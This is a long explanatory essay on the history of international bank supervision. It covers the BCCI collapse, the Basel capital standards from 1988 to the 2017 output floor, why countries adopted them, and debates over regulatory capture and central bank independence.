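The prime minister, John Major, rejected the idea that regulators were to blame and attributed the collapse to "a gigantic and monstrous criminal fraud" (Major 1993, *Mr Major's Comments on BCCI*). The point has some force, since fraudsters set out to deceive supervisors, and the government told the Commons in November 1992 that the fraud had emerged only once the single auditor and the college were in place (Hansard). That suggests sharing information did help. Major's explanation accounts for much less of what happened after the auditors' warnings in early 1990. Those warnings were not proof, but by then the Bank's main difficulty seems to have been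 deciding to act, which a legal gateway for sharing information could not solve.

### The minimum standards of 1992

In the mid-1980s, several members of the Committee told the GAO that setting minimum standards for supervisors would exceed its authority or infringe national sovereignty. A year after BCCI closed, they did it anyway. The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) turned parts of the Concordat into four standards that members expected one another to observe:

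1. A capable home authority supervises every international bank on a consolidated basis.
2. The home and host authorities both consent before a bank opens an office abroad.
3. Home authorities have the right to gather information from their banks' foreign offices.
4. A host authority that finds any of these standards unmet may restrict the bank or keep it out.

Host countries could enforce the other standards to some extent by refusing entry. The Committee's members controlled access to the main financial markets, so they could now stop a bank from expanding there if it was poorly supervised at home. A host could still admit such a bank, but only if it supervised the local offices itself. Under these standards, the Bank of England would have had to judge whether Luxembourg could supervise BCCI as a whole. If it decided that Luxembourg could not and was doing nothing about it, the Bank of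 England would have had to refuse BCCI new offices or supervise the local offices itself.

The Committee changed much less about how supervisors exchanged information. It concluded that how much they could share still depended on the case, and that a minimum standard for it would not be useful. Members promised their best efforts to share information, particularly when there were documented allegations of fraud. Securities regulators did later reach a common agreement on sharing information.

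However, the standards indirectly discouraged strict secrecy laws, because a country that had them could harm its own banks' prospects abroad. Before approving a new office, the home and host authorities were supposed to have an understanding that each could gather information from its own banks' offices in the other's territory. A Hong Kong paper, *Proposed Criteria for Assessing the Home Supervisor's Capabilities*, listed the legal power to exchange information with host authorities among the things to check.

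Progress was slow, however. In June 1996, supervisors from 140 countries endorsed 29 further recommendations on cross-border supervision and planned a survey to check whether the remaining obstacles were being removed (Basel Committee, 1996).

### For and against closed meetings

The Basel Committee's secrecy had critics well before BCCI. In 1983, the chairman of the US House Banking Committee complained that the public knew too little about a body whose decisions affected banking rules around the world, and Congress ordered the review that led to the GAO report. GAO staff did not get the Basel Committee's minutes, internal studies or papers on current work, and their request to attend the 1984 international conference of bank supervisors was refused.

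Legislators could not judge whether officials had been too gentle with banks without seeing what the officials had discussed. Skinner's warning that opacity makes capture easier applies here too. Secrecy can also harm a bank's customers, as it did at BCCI, where they could keep depositing money for more than a year after the auditors had raised their concerns with the Bank of England.

Supervisors reply that they would not share information without secrecy. American representatives told the GAO that they had to withhold documents because other members were sensitive about disclosure. In the 1990 supplement, the Basel Committee noted that a supervisor called to testify in a civil case could warn that the flow of information "would dry up" if the court insisted. Publicity can also start a run on a bank that might have recovered. Supervisors benefit from the argument that sharing depends on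 secrecy, and it is hard to test because nobody can count the warnings they would have kept to themselves without it.

The GAO thought supervisors needed a high level of confidentiality when discussing individual banks, but not for general principles or summaries of their work. It pointed to unpublished papers on how to approve foreign offices and how to share information, which revealed nothing about any particular bank. The Committee's experience supports this view. It had already published the Concordat in 1981, and in 1985 the governors agreed for the first time to give its annual report to anyone who asked. Members still promised each other more information in 1990 and 1992, so this openness does not seem to have deterred them.

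The British government similarly limited what it disclosed about BCCI. Bingham took evidence in private, partly to encourage witnesses and partly to protect criminal trials. In July 1992, *Publication Of Bingham Report Into Bcci* (Vaz, 1992) called on the government to publish the whole report before the summer recess, and 157 MPs signed the motion. The chancellor published the report that October, unamended but without the appendices. Parliament could then examine the Bank of England's conduct, though BCCI had by then been closed for more than fifteen months.

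## 1980 to 2017: how the capital ratio became the common measure

In the 1970s a supervisor could tell a foreign colleague that a bank was in trouble, but the two had no common figure for how strong the bank was. The natural measure was capital, which is mainly the money shareholders have put in and the profits the bank has kept. Losses use up capital first, so a bank with more of it can lose more before its depositors are at risk. But the countries in the Basel Committee did not agree on what to count as capital or what to compare it with.

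### Why there was no common number before 1988

The members knew from the beginning that their capital rules differed widely. In 1974 several countries sent in descriptions of their rules. Goodhart (2011), in *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988*, recounts that continental European countries tended to require risk-weighted ratios, while the English-speaking countries had no formal ratio at all. Countries also differed over subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts. West Germany did not count it as capital, while Luxembourg accepted up to 50 per cent. The Committee described these differences without trying to decide which practice was best.

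Any common definition of capital would have immediately made some countries' banks look weaker. Amrein (2024), in *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, describes the Swiss case. The big Swiss banks kept hidden reserves, profits left out of the published accounts, and from 1961 they could count some of these as capital. By 1974 their hidden reserves were 2.2 billion francs, more than the 1.9 billion that shareholders had paid in.

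The British objected in principle to fixed numbers. A 1980 paper by the Bank of England and the banks argued against minimum ratios and against publishing any bank's ratio, because a bank in a crisis would find it harder to raise capital if everyone could see how little it had. The banks lobbied for this secrecy and feared that publication would make them hold more capital than they needed. Blunden thought in 1975 that liquidity probably mattered even more than capital.

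Competition between banks was a further obstacle. Alexandre Lamfalussy, an economist at the BIS, wanted to use capital ratios and similar tools to slow the growth of bank lending. According to the National Bank of Belgium's *The BIS and the Latin American debt crisis of the 1980s*, policy-makers could not agree on any concrete step, partly because each country worried about the competitive position of its own banks. The Committee also preferred to focus on the safety of individual banks.

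### Accounts, national ratios and the debt crisis

Both figures in a capital ratio come from the balance sheet, which banks already had to prepare and auditors already checked. Supervisors therefore only had to agree on how to read it. Accounts were also becoming more informative. When the big British banks disclosed their hidden reserves in 1969, their average ratio of capital to assets rose to 7.4 per cent, though the banks were hardly any stronger. As consolidated supervision spread after 1978, a ratio could cover a whole banking group.

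Several authorities were by then weighting assets for risk. The US Federal Reserve had done so since the 1950s. The Bank of England's 1980 paper set weights from zero for balances at the Bank to 200 per cent for property that a bank owned, probably because British property prices had recently collapsed. An advisory committee of the European Economic Community used three weights (0, 20 and 100 per cent), all of which later appeared in the Basel rules. In 1981 Switzerland adopted a system with fifteen classes of asset. Goodhart points out that some officials sat on two or three of the committees that worked on capital, so the methods spread easily.

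The United States set its first numerical minimums for bank capital in 1981. The Federal Reserve and the Comptroller's office required small banks to hold core capital of 6 per cent of assets, and regional banks 5 per cent. They exempted the multinational banks, arguing that their business was too complex for a single number. Contemporaries suspected the real reason was that these banks would have fallen short of a minimum.

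These banks had also lent heavily to Latin America, where governments began to run out of money to repay them in 1982. The average American bank's capital had fallen from 8.6 per cent of assets in 1962 to 5.3 per cent in 1980. In 1983 the US government asked Congress to approve a larger contribution to the International Monetary Fund. In return, Congress demanded stricter capital rules for American banks. It also asked for countries to bring their capital rules closer together, so that American banks would not lose business to foreign rivals. Japanese banks were the main worry because they were growing fast with much less capital.

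In 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed to the governors in Basel that banks hold capital of at least 5 per cent of their total assets, unweighted. The governors rejected this minimum, but Drach found in the archives that they told the Committee to work on convergence and let its chairman, Cooke, make recommendations that some members opposed. The Committee began to calculate how well large banks would score under several definitions of capital. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a capital agreement, which Japan joined later that year, and this put pressure on the other members to move faster.

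The Basel Committee's *Proposals for International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Standards* followed in December 1987. It aimed to strengthen international banks and to remove a source of unfair competition between them.

Accounts and national ratios existed before 1982 but had not been enough to produce an agreement. The debt crisis gave governments a reason to want one. But the Committee probably could not have written a detailed formula in under four years if its members had not already tried out most of the parts in their own countries.

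### The 1988 formula

The governors endorsed the final text, the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), in July. It is usually called Basel I or the 1988 Accord. The rule is:

capital ÷ (asset 1 × its weight + asset 2 × its weight + …) ≥ 8%

At least half of the capital had to be core capital, meaning ordinary shares, some preference shares and published reserves. The rest could be supplementary capital, which included hidden reserves, general provisions against future losses and a limited amount of subordinated debt. Banks had until the end of 1990 to reach 7.25 per cent and until the end of 1992 to reach 8 per cent.

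There were four main weights. The lowest was for lending to governments in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Here is how they apply to a bank with assets of 700:

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of OECD governments | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Claims on OECD banks | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Home mortgages | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Company loans | 300 | 100% | 300 |
| Total | 700 | | 420 |

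The bank needs capital of 33.6, which is 8 per cent of its weighted assets of 420, and at least 16.8 of that must be core capital. If it sold its government bonds and lent the money to companies, its weighted assets would rise to 520 and it would need capital of 41.6.

The formula also covered promises that do not appear on the balance sheet. A bank multiplied the amount of the promise by a conversion factor and by the weight for the customer. If it agreed to lend a company 100 at any time in the next two years, the factor was 50 per cent and the weight 100 per cent, so the promise counted as 50 and required capital of 4. A promise for one year or less counted as zero.

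Suppose the bank in the table replaces its 300 of safe company loans with 300 of risky ones. If 0.1 per cent of the safe loans default each year, and the bank loses 45 per cent of each loan that defaults, it can expect to lose about 0.14 a year. If 4 per cent of the risky loans default, it can expect to lose 5.4. But all company loans have a weight of 100 per cent, so the bank still needs 33.6 of capital.

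### What a shared ratio made easier

The Basel Committee argued that a weighted ratio gave a fairer comparison between countries than an unweighted one. Banks in one country may hold mostly government bonds while banks in another lend mostly to companies, and an unweighted ratio would require the same capital from both. It would also give banks a reason to avoid safe, easily sold assets, because these earn little and would need as much capital as anything else.

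The 8 per cent threshold eased the dilemma Kapstein had described. If every member enforced the same minimum, none could let its banks undercut the others by holding less capital than that. A minimum also gave supervisors a definite point at which to act. They could still demand more than 8 per cent, and some did.

Because the Committee published the method, bankers, investors and legislators could all discuss the same number. Core capital was visible in a bank's accounts. A ratio also contains no information about individual customers, so most of the secrecy laws that had made it hard for supervisors to share details did not apply to it. But Amrein found that the Bank of England still set a separate, confidential minimum for each British bank, as it had before 1988.

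The ratios were also not fully comparable, even though a single threshold applied to them. National authorities could choose which kinds of supplementary capital to accept, whether to give government bonds a low weight instead of zero, and which of two methods to use for measuring the risk on swaps and similar contracts. The Committee expected its members' discretion over weights to have a negligible effect on the ratios. It was more worried about provisions, the sums that banks set aside for bad loans, because tax and accounting rules for these varied widely. A bank that has been slow to recognise its losses can report the same ratio as one that has already written them off.

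### What it left out, and how banks used the gaps

The 1988 formula covered credit risk, the danger that a borrower will not repay. It did not cover losses from changes in interest rates, exchange rates or share prices, although national supervisors could add some of these. It also did not account for concentration, so the bank in the table would need 24 of capital for its company loans whether it had lent to 300 companies or to one.

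The rules also distinguished crudely between countries. A loan of more than a year to a bank in an OECD country had a risk weight of 20 per cent, against 100 per cent for a similar loan to a bank elsewhere. South Korea's entry into the OECD in December 1996 therefore cut the capital required for long-term loans to its banks by four-fifths, a year before the country needed an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund.

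Gaps like these encourage regulatory arbitrage, in which a bank rearranges its business so that it needs less capital without taking correspondingly less risk. In the simplest form, a bank switches from safe to risky company loans and earns more interest on the same capital. Banks also took advantage of the rule for promises to lend by offering companies 364-day credit lines, which needed no capital, and renewing them each year.

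Securitisation was more important. In a securitisation, a bank sells a pool of loans to a company created for the purpose, which pays for them by selling bonds to investors. Suppose the pool is worth 100 and the bank reassures investors by promising to bear the first 5 of any losses. If losses rarely exceed 5, the bank has kept nearly all of the risk. It needed capital of 8 before the sale, but needs only 0.4 afterwards if its supervisor treats the promise as an ordinary company loan of 5. Even if the supervisor required capital of 5 to cover the whole promise, the bank would need less than before.

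Securitisation has legitimate uses too. Investors take on the risk of very large losses, and the bank gets cash it can lend again. But a flat weight encourages a bank to sell its safest loans, for which 8 per cent is more capital than the risk justifies, and to keep the riskier ones. The longer banks had to adapt to the 1988 weights, the less a foreign supervisor could infer about a bank's risks from a ratio of 8 per cent.

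### Basel II and the banks' own estimates

The Committee tried to solve this by making the weights follow risk more closely. In 1996 it added a capital charge for trading losses, which banks could calculate with their own models. Basel II, published in 2004, extended this approach to loans. Smaller banks could use weights based on a borrower's credit rating, while large banks could estimate the risk themselves with their supervisor's approval.

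Under the more advanced method, a bank estimated how likely each borrower was to default within a year and how much of the loan it would lose if that happened. The Committee's formula then converted these estimates into a weight, based on the losses in a year so bad that only one in a thousand should be worse. The table applies this formula to the 300 of company loans from the earlier example, assuming that the bank loses 45 per cent of any loan that defaults and that the loans have two and a half years to run. It leaves out a general surcharge of 6 per cent.

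| Bank's estimate of defaults per year | Weight | Capital needed for 300 of loans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 7.1 |
| 0.25% | 49% | 11.9 |
| 4% | 140% | 33.5 |

Under the 1988 rules, the required capital was 24 in every row. Basel II corrected the main fault shown in the worked example by requiring far more capital from a bank that switched to risky loans.

It also made banks' capital ratios harder to compare. A bank that estimated a default rate of 0.25 per cent needed two-thirds more capital than one that estimated 0.1 per cent for the same borrowers. With 500 such borrowers, the lower estimate implies an average of two defaults every four years and the higher one five, so it could take decades of records to show which was right. The bank had an obvious interest in the lower figure. Supervisors had to approve the models, but they could not easily prove that an estimate was too optimistic.

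### The studies of 2013

After the 2008 financial crisis, many investors and supervisors doubted that banks' capital ratios were comparable. This was hard to check from published figures, because a bank with a low average risk weight might have safe assets or an optimistic model. The Basel Committee separated the two explanations by asking banks to assess the same assets.

The Basel Committee first compared banks' risk calculations for trading. For its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk*, published in January 2013, 15 international banks calculated the risk of identical hypothetical portfolios and got different results. The risk-weighted assets in the banks' own published reports also varied considerably, and the banks disclosed too little for outsiders to work out why. The Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets for market risk in the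 trading book* repeated the exercise with more complicated portfolios, and the banks' results varied more as the portfolios became more complex.

The Basel Committee's study of ordinary lending, *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book*, came out in July 2013. It used supervisors' data on more than 100 major banks, along with estimates from 32 international banks for a common set of governments, banks and companies as borrowers. It found that most of the variation in average risk weights across the larger group came from real differences in what the banks owned, as the rules intend, but a material part came from differences in banks' and supervisors' practices.

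The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk but disagreed about how risky they were in absolute terms. To show the size of the disagreement, the Committee calculated what a bank with a capital ratio of 10 per cent would report if it used another bank's methods. Using the methods of the most extreme banks, the ratio could be as low as 8 per cent or as high as 12, although most banks fell within a narrower range.

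A bank with capital of 10 would report weighted assets of 125 at one extreme and about 83 at the other. With the same loans and the same capital, it would be right at the 1988 minimum in the first case and look comfortably above it in the second.

The estimates differed most for governments and least for companies. The Committee suggested lack of data as one cause, since these borrowers seldom default. The differences therefore do not prove that banks were manipulating their models. The comparison of identical borrowers also excluded household loans, such as mortgages. Still, a supervisor who saw a capital ratio of 12 per cent at one foreign bank and 10 per cent at another could no longer assume that the first was safer.

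### The output floor

The Committee wanted to keep risk-sensitive weights but also wanted comparable ratios. Its main compromise was the output floor, which lets a bank use its own models but stops its total weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of the total under the standard weights. According to the Basel Committee, the governors and heads of supervision endorsed the floor on 7 December 2017 as part of a package of reforms.

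Suppose a bank's total is 420 under the standard weights and 250 under its own models. The floor is 72.5 per cent of 420, so the bank must use 304.5. At 8 per cent, it needs about 24.4 of capital, rather than the 20 it would need using its models alone.

The floor limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic estimates, but two banks above it can still report different ratios for the same loans because their models differ. The floor also brings back a little of the old problem, because a bank whose loans are very safe must hold capital as if they were riskier, which gives it a reason to replace them with riskier ones.

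By 2017 the Committee had also adopted, as a second safeguard, a simple rule that core capital must be at least 3 per cent of total exposures. This was much like the unweighted ratio that the governors had rejected when Volcker proposed it in 1984.

These repairs made the rules longer. The whole 1988 Accord is about 30 pages long. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, one of several standards in the current framework, is 44 pages long in its August 2026 version. The Committee also runs a programme that compares members' rules with the agreed text, and its page on the programme, *RCAP*, dates the first assessments of the 2017 changes to risk weights to 2025.

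### Negotiated more than discovered

The Swiss experts who drafted their country's first banking law in 1934 thought capital should ideally depend on the risk of a bank's assets. But they decided nobody could measure that risk, since doing so was "not like reading the temperature on a thermometer", in Amrein's translation. They settled for a rough rule that treated mortgages and government bonds more leniently than other assets.

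Parts of the Basel ratio do reflect something real. The Basel Committee gave mortgages a lower weight because they had caused very few losses in most countries, and the banks in the 2013 study ranked borrowers in much the same order. Goodhart thinks the 8 per cent figure "emerged naturally", because calculations showed that most banks already held between 7 and 10 per cent.

The Accord's 8 per cent minimum owed little to any theory of how much capital a bank needs, and the Accord contains no estimate of how many bank failures it would prevent. Proposals had aimed at 10 per cent in 1985 and 9 per cent in 1987. At those levels French and Japanese banks fell short, and British and American banks needed to count subordinated debt to pass.

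The definition of capital shows the bargaining even more clearly. The list of acceptable instruments names at least one from each of Canada, France, West Germany, Britain and the United States. Banks could count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings, which were typically large at Japanese banks. One member, unnamed in the text, recorded its view that only core capital should count.

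Outsiders influenced the result too. The Basel Committee's *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence* acknowledges comments from national banking associations, supervisors in other countries and other interested parties. The Committee's 1987 proposals offered a choice between treating all foreign countries alike and favouring a select group. Banks overwhelmingly wanted the select group, as did the member countries in the European Community, which had promised to treat claims on each other's governments and banks equally. The output floor was a similar bargain. In 2016 the Committee was considering anything from 60 to 90 per cent.

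A negotiated number can work as a common measure if everyone calculates it the same way and banks that miss it face consequences. Basel I came fairly close to this for ordinary loans, despite its national options. Under Basel II the method was still public, but banks could get different figures for the same assets. The ratio was therefore easiest to compare under Basel I, when the method was crudest. Whether the ratio made banks safer, and how far access to the American and British markets pushed other countries to adopt it, are separate questions.

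The Committee had no common formula or threshold for its first thirteen years, yet it produced two versions of the Concordat and an agreement on consolidation. It therefore did not need a common measure to start or to agree on who should supervise what. The capital standard required one because it consisted of little else. For that, the supervisors could start with audited accounts in units that everyone understood, an advantage that designers of AI evaluation scores do not have.

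## 1988 to 2026: why countries adopted the rules and how far they worked

The founders wrote the 1988 Accord for their own international banks, but more than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s. The political scientist Bryce Quillin points out that they did so without any enforcement mechanism or systematic campaign to promote it. The founders probably had different reasons for adopting it than later adopters did, because the founders bargained over the text and could have blocked it, while later adopters had to decide whether to copy a finished rule.

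### Why the founders agreed

Slaughter (2004) gives the most optimistic explanation in *A New World Order*. She thinks officials who meet regularly, exchange information and care about their reputation with one another come to see problems in similar ways, so their national rules converge without anyone forcing them. This fits the Basel Committee's early work on consolidation fairly well but fits the capital rules badly, since three founding members opposed them even after years of meetings.

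In their 1998 article *Redistributive Cooperation*, Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors explain the adoption of the rules mainly by power. They argue that an international standard could satisfy both Congress and the American banks by shifting part of the cost of stricter rules to foreign banks, above all Japanese ones. Japan had no reason to accept this while it could keep its existing rules. That changed in January 1987, when the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard that they could apply to any foreign bank that wanted to do business in New York or London. Other governments could now either help write the common rule or risk having their banks meet one that two competitors had written.

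Beth Simmons gave a milder version in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001). She asked whether foreign regulators had their own reasons to copy the leading financial centres, and how much they would harm those centres if they refused. For bank capital, she thought the incentive to copy was strong, since lenders and investors may charge a bank more if it looks thinly capitalised. On this view, the largest centres set the standard and much of the pressure to adopt it comes from markets, so open threats are seldom necessary. Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) extended the argument to other industries. He held that international standards work when the governments with the largest markets agree on them, and that expert networks mostly carry out what those governments want.

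In *Regulating Capital* (2007), David Singer described the domestic pressures on regulators in the leading countries. Legislators blame them if banks fail, and banks blame them if strict rules drive away business. In calm times a regulator can find a level of strictness that satisfies both. After a crisis, or when foreign competition grows, there may be no such level, and an international rule becomes attractive as a way out of the dilemma Kapstein described. This explains why the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, which were under pressure after 1982, asked for the Accord, while the Japanese finance ministry, which had growing banks and little to gain, did not.

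The timing supports Oatley and Nabors. Cooke's committee had worked on convergence since 1984 without an agreement, but it had a full proposal within eleven months of the American and British announcement. Still, the two countries did not simply dictate the result. The governors had turned down Volcker's unweighted ratio, and the final text let Japanese banks count part of the gains on their shareholdings as capital. The Accord also probably did not move much money away from Japan. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996), John Wagster's study of bank share prices around the main announcements, found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained about 32 per cent. Share prices are an imperfect guide during a stock market boom, but one would not expect this gain if investors had thought the Accord would cost Japanese banks money. Singer's argument is compatible with the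 power argument, because it explains why American officials wanted a common rule, while the power argument explains how they got it.

"Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits" (2009), law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier's summary of his argument for the blog Opinio Juris, takes issue directly with Slaughter. Verdier argues that because regulators answer to people at home, a network can settle matters on which everyone gains from doing the same thing. It does much worse when an agreement creates losers, or when each member would gain from quietly breaking it. A response on the same blog defended networks and listed bank capital first among their achievements. It summarized Verdier's claim as being that members can ignore a network's requests whenever they find them unpalatable.

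The capital accord is hard for either side to explain. It created losers, so by Verdier's reasoning the Committee should have failed unless something outside it overcame the conflict. The American and British announcement seems to have done that. But the Committee still had to turn a two-country deal into a text that twelve countries could sign, and it is hard to see who else could have done so in eleven months.

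### Why everyone else followed

*Compliance and International Soft Law* (Ho 2002), the best-known statistical study of adoption, compared 107 countries to find which economic and political features were associated with implementing the 1988 Accord. Market forces explained part of the pattern, which Ho read as evidence that governments care about their reputation with investors. Democracies were consistently more likely to implement the Accord. Weaker evidence linked corruption and divided government to less implementation.

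Ho also found that countries with past banking crises were less likely to comply. This contradicts the simple idea that governments adopt capital rules because they have learned from a crisis. It does not refute Singer's argument, which explains why regulators in leading countries ask for an international rule. A country whose banks have just lost most of their capital may also be unable to meet an 8 per cent minimum, whatever its regulators have learned.

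Chey (2007) disputes the market explanation in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, a study of South Korea and Taiwan. Chey argued that the two countries are not good examples of market pressure, though they would be expected to be, since both adopted the Accord without having helped to write it. Evidence from two countries cannot overturn a comparison of 107, but researchers can examine officials' motives in a close study, whereas they can only infer them from a statistical comparison.

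Later adopters had more varied reasons. Emily Jones (2020), introducing a volume on the politics of banking regulation in developing countries, gives the example of Iran. Three days after governments lifted economic sanctions in January 2016, the governor of its central bank announced that it would move quickly to implement the latest international banking standards. Iran had more urgent banking problems, and the announcement was probably aimed at foreign banks deciding whether to deal with Iranian ones. The volume also describes politicians who wanted foreign investment, regulators who wanted their peers' respect, and local banks that planned to expand abroad. The IMF and the World Bank often advised countries to adopt the standards too. Ethiopia, whose government kept foreign banks out and directed credit itself, had much less reason to adopt the newer standards and largely did not.

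*Basel standards and developing countries*, an MFW4A article on the research project behind Jones's volume, cites a 2015 survey by the Financial Stability Institute, a training body at the BIS. Of 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee, 90 had implemented Basel II at least partly or were doing so. A separate count in the survey found 81 jurisdictions that had taken steps towards at least one part of Basel III. The article calls the standards costly and a poor match for many developing countries' financial systems. If so, the governments that adopted them were not simply choosing the rules that best suited their banks.

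Slaughter's explanation works better for the countries that adopted the rules later than for the founders, because peer respect and training are close to what she had in mind. But regulators in those later countries wanted respect for meeting a standard that the largest financial centres had already chosen.

### Adopting a rule and following it

The number of countries that adopted the rules is a poor measure of how strictly they applied them. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all formally complied with the Accord for most of the period from 1988 to 2003. But in the late 1990s, Japan let its struggling banks count expected tax savings as core capital. A bank could collect those savings only if it made profits again, so this capital would have been worthless if the bank had failed.

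Walter (2004), in *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?*, studied financial standards in East Asia and doubted that international institutions had a strong interest in exposing how often countries fell short. An institution that promotes a standard looks more successful if adoption appears wide. But by 2014 the Basel Committee's own reviewers were willing to criticise powerful members. That year they graded the European Union's version of Basel III "materially non-compliant", the second lowest of four grades.

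In his doctoral thesis, *The effects of international soft law on state behaviour* (2004), Quillin tried to measure how far credit risk rules in 18 developed states converged between 1988 and 2000, and to identify the political and economic factors that explain the differences. Measuring degrees of compliance tests the Accord better than classing each country as compliant or not, though the thesis still examines governments' rules and not what banks did.

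The main early evidence on how the banks themselves responded is *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review by a working group of the Basel Committee. The average capital ratio of major banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. For a bank with risk-weighted assets of 420, that would mean an increase in capital from about 39 to 47. Jackson and colleagues concluded that fixed minimums had led the weaker banks to hold higher ratios than they otherwise would have.

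They found it harder to say how much safer this made the system. Banks can raise their capital ratios by finding new capital or by lending less. Raghavan's *BIS study confirms some perceptions of Basle accord* reported at the time that pressure to meet the minimum may have led some banks to cut lending when new capital was too expensive. Banks were also selling or rearranging loans to get round the weights, so some of the improvement existed only on paper. American banks might have raised capital anyway, because Congress passed a law in 1991 that required supervisors to act against weakly capitalised banks, and investors were more nervous after the debt crisis.

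Research on banks outside the United States lagged behind. Van Roy (2005) wrote in *The impact of the 1988 Basel Accord on banks' capital ratios* that very little was known about how these banks had reacted to the Accord, even though governments had already agreed on its successor.

### Central bank independence spread at the same time

Formal central bank independence might have helped the rules spread after 1988, though the founders did not need it to reach agreement that year. *The Evolution of Central Bank Governance around the World* (2007), by Christopher Crowe and Ellen Meade, measures legal independence on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the governor's term and dismissal, who decides monetary policy, the bank's legal objectives, and how freely the government can borrow from it. The average score rose from about 0.3 in the 1980s to about 0.6 in 2003.

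New Zealand passed a law making its central bank more independent in 1989. France followed in 1993, partly because the Maastricht Treaty required independence for countries joining the euro, and Japan did so in 1997. Most of the increase in independence therefore came after the founders had agreed on the Accord, in the same decade that other countries adopted it.

Central bank independence and the Basel rules spread in the same decade, and could easily have had a common cause. Former communist countries were writing new central bank laws and new banking laws together, often with IMF advice, and governments that wanted foreign capital had reasons to do both. The Basel Committee also encouraged some of the independence, asking in its 1997 *Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* for supervisors to have "operational independence".

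Britain shows why the index is a poor guide to supervision. In May 1997 the new Labour government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Two weeks later the government announced that the Bank would lose bank supervision to a new agency. Britain's independence score on the index rose, even though the Bank no longer supervised any banks.

Central bank independence is not a leading factor in Ho's main findings or Jones's explanation, and it is hard to find a study that isolates its effect on compliance with Basel. Theories disagree about the direction of that effect. An independent supervisor can more easily enforce an unpopular rule, but if Singer is right, a supervisor who has nothing to fear from legislators has less need of an international agreement.

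### The Federal Reserve under pressure

The Federal Reserve had unusually strong legal protection in 1974, and President Donald Trump has tested it since 2025. In August 2025 he tried to fire Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's board, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Removing her would let Trump appoint someone more willing to cut interest rates.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that a president cannot fire the board's seven members without cause (Rugaber 2026, *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*). The court left the meaning of "cause" fairly vague. Cook kept her post while the lower courts considered her case, but the court said in a footnote that Trump could try again to fire her after giving her proper notice and a chance to respond.

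The White House then set up a committee of three administration officials, including Trump's chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett. Cook refused in November to appear before it, and her lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The hearing is due on 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's report of her refusal. The Fed could evidently still defy the president on rates. It raised them in September for the first time in more than three years, and Trump attacked a "hostile" board while defending its chairman, Kevin Warsh, whom he had chosen (Carter, *Trump rips 'hostile' Fed board after interest rate hike but defends Warsh*, 2026).

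The Fed's bank supervision has weaker protection than its monetary policy. Trump's executive order of February 2025 put independent agencies' regulations under White House review, exempting the Fed's monetary policy but not its regulation of banks. In *What comes next for the Fed's regulatory independence?*, published in July, Campbell (2026) judged that the Supreme Court had probably left the Fed free to decide its own approach to bank oversight for now. He expected challenges, because on the day of the Cook ruling the court had also decided that presidents may fire the heads of other independent agencies at will. Vigna (2026), in *The Federal Reserve's not-quite-as-independent independence*, thought the president might use the Fed's regulatory role against it.

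The wider ruling matters for Basel because the Fed writes American capital rules jointly with the Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The court's reasoning, as reported in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026), seems to leave the Corporation's leaders open to dismissal. The United States is still a member of the Committee and is writing Basel rules. If loss of independence damages cooperation, the damage may take years to show.

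### The case against calling Basel a success

The capital rules did well by the first two standards for success, agreement and adoption. The 2008 crisis is the main reason to doubt that they met the third, changing how banks behaved. Lehman Brothers reported a core capital ratio of about 11 per cent a few days before it went bankrupt. British supervisors approved Northern Rock's use of Basel II models in June 2007, which led the bank to announce a higher dividend. Depositors were queuing to withdraw their money that September.

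Northern Rock ran out of cash while it still had capital. The Committee had no common minimum for liquidity at the time and added liquidity standards only after the crisis. Even with those standards in place, Credit Suisse needed a rescue in March 2023, despite reporting a core capital ratio of 14.1 per cent for the end of 2022. Still, a bank failure cannot show that the rules did no good, since without them banks might have held less capital and failed sooner.

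Critics also make a second argument, which Ranjit Lall set out in *From failure to failure* (2012), that the largest banks wrote the rules for themselves. Large international banks reached the Committee early in the work on Basel II, before smaller banks and other critics were paying attention, and they knew more about risk models than the supervisors did. By the time others objected, the main choices were hard to reverse. The large banks got permission to use their own estimates of risk, which they expected to lower their capital requirements.

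A trial run supports his view of who stood to gain. The American agencies tested the draft rules on 26 banks and reported in 2005 that required capital would fall by 15.5 per cent in total and by about 26 per cent at the median bank.

In *Transnational regulatory capture?* (2012), Kevin Young drew on interviews and lobbying records to dispute the idea that banks had captured the Basel Committee. He agreed that banks had excellent access to the Committee but found that their influence varied a good deal and that regulators often turned them down. In one important case, banks wanted to use full models of their loan portfolios, including how likely borrowers are to default together. Basel II let them estimate each borrower's risk but used the Committee's own formula for the likelihood of joint default.

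The American reaction to the trial run also supports Young. The agencies delayed the rules and limited how far a bank's capital requirement could fall. Lall seems right that large banks shaped the basic design, and Young seems right that "capture" is too strong a word for what followed. Neither disputes that the Committee depended on the banks for technical knowledge.

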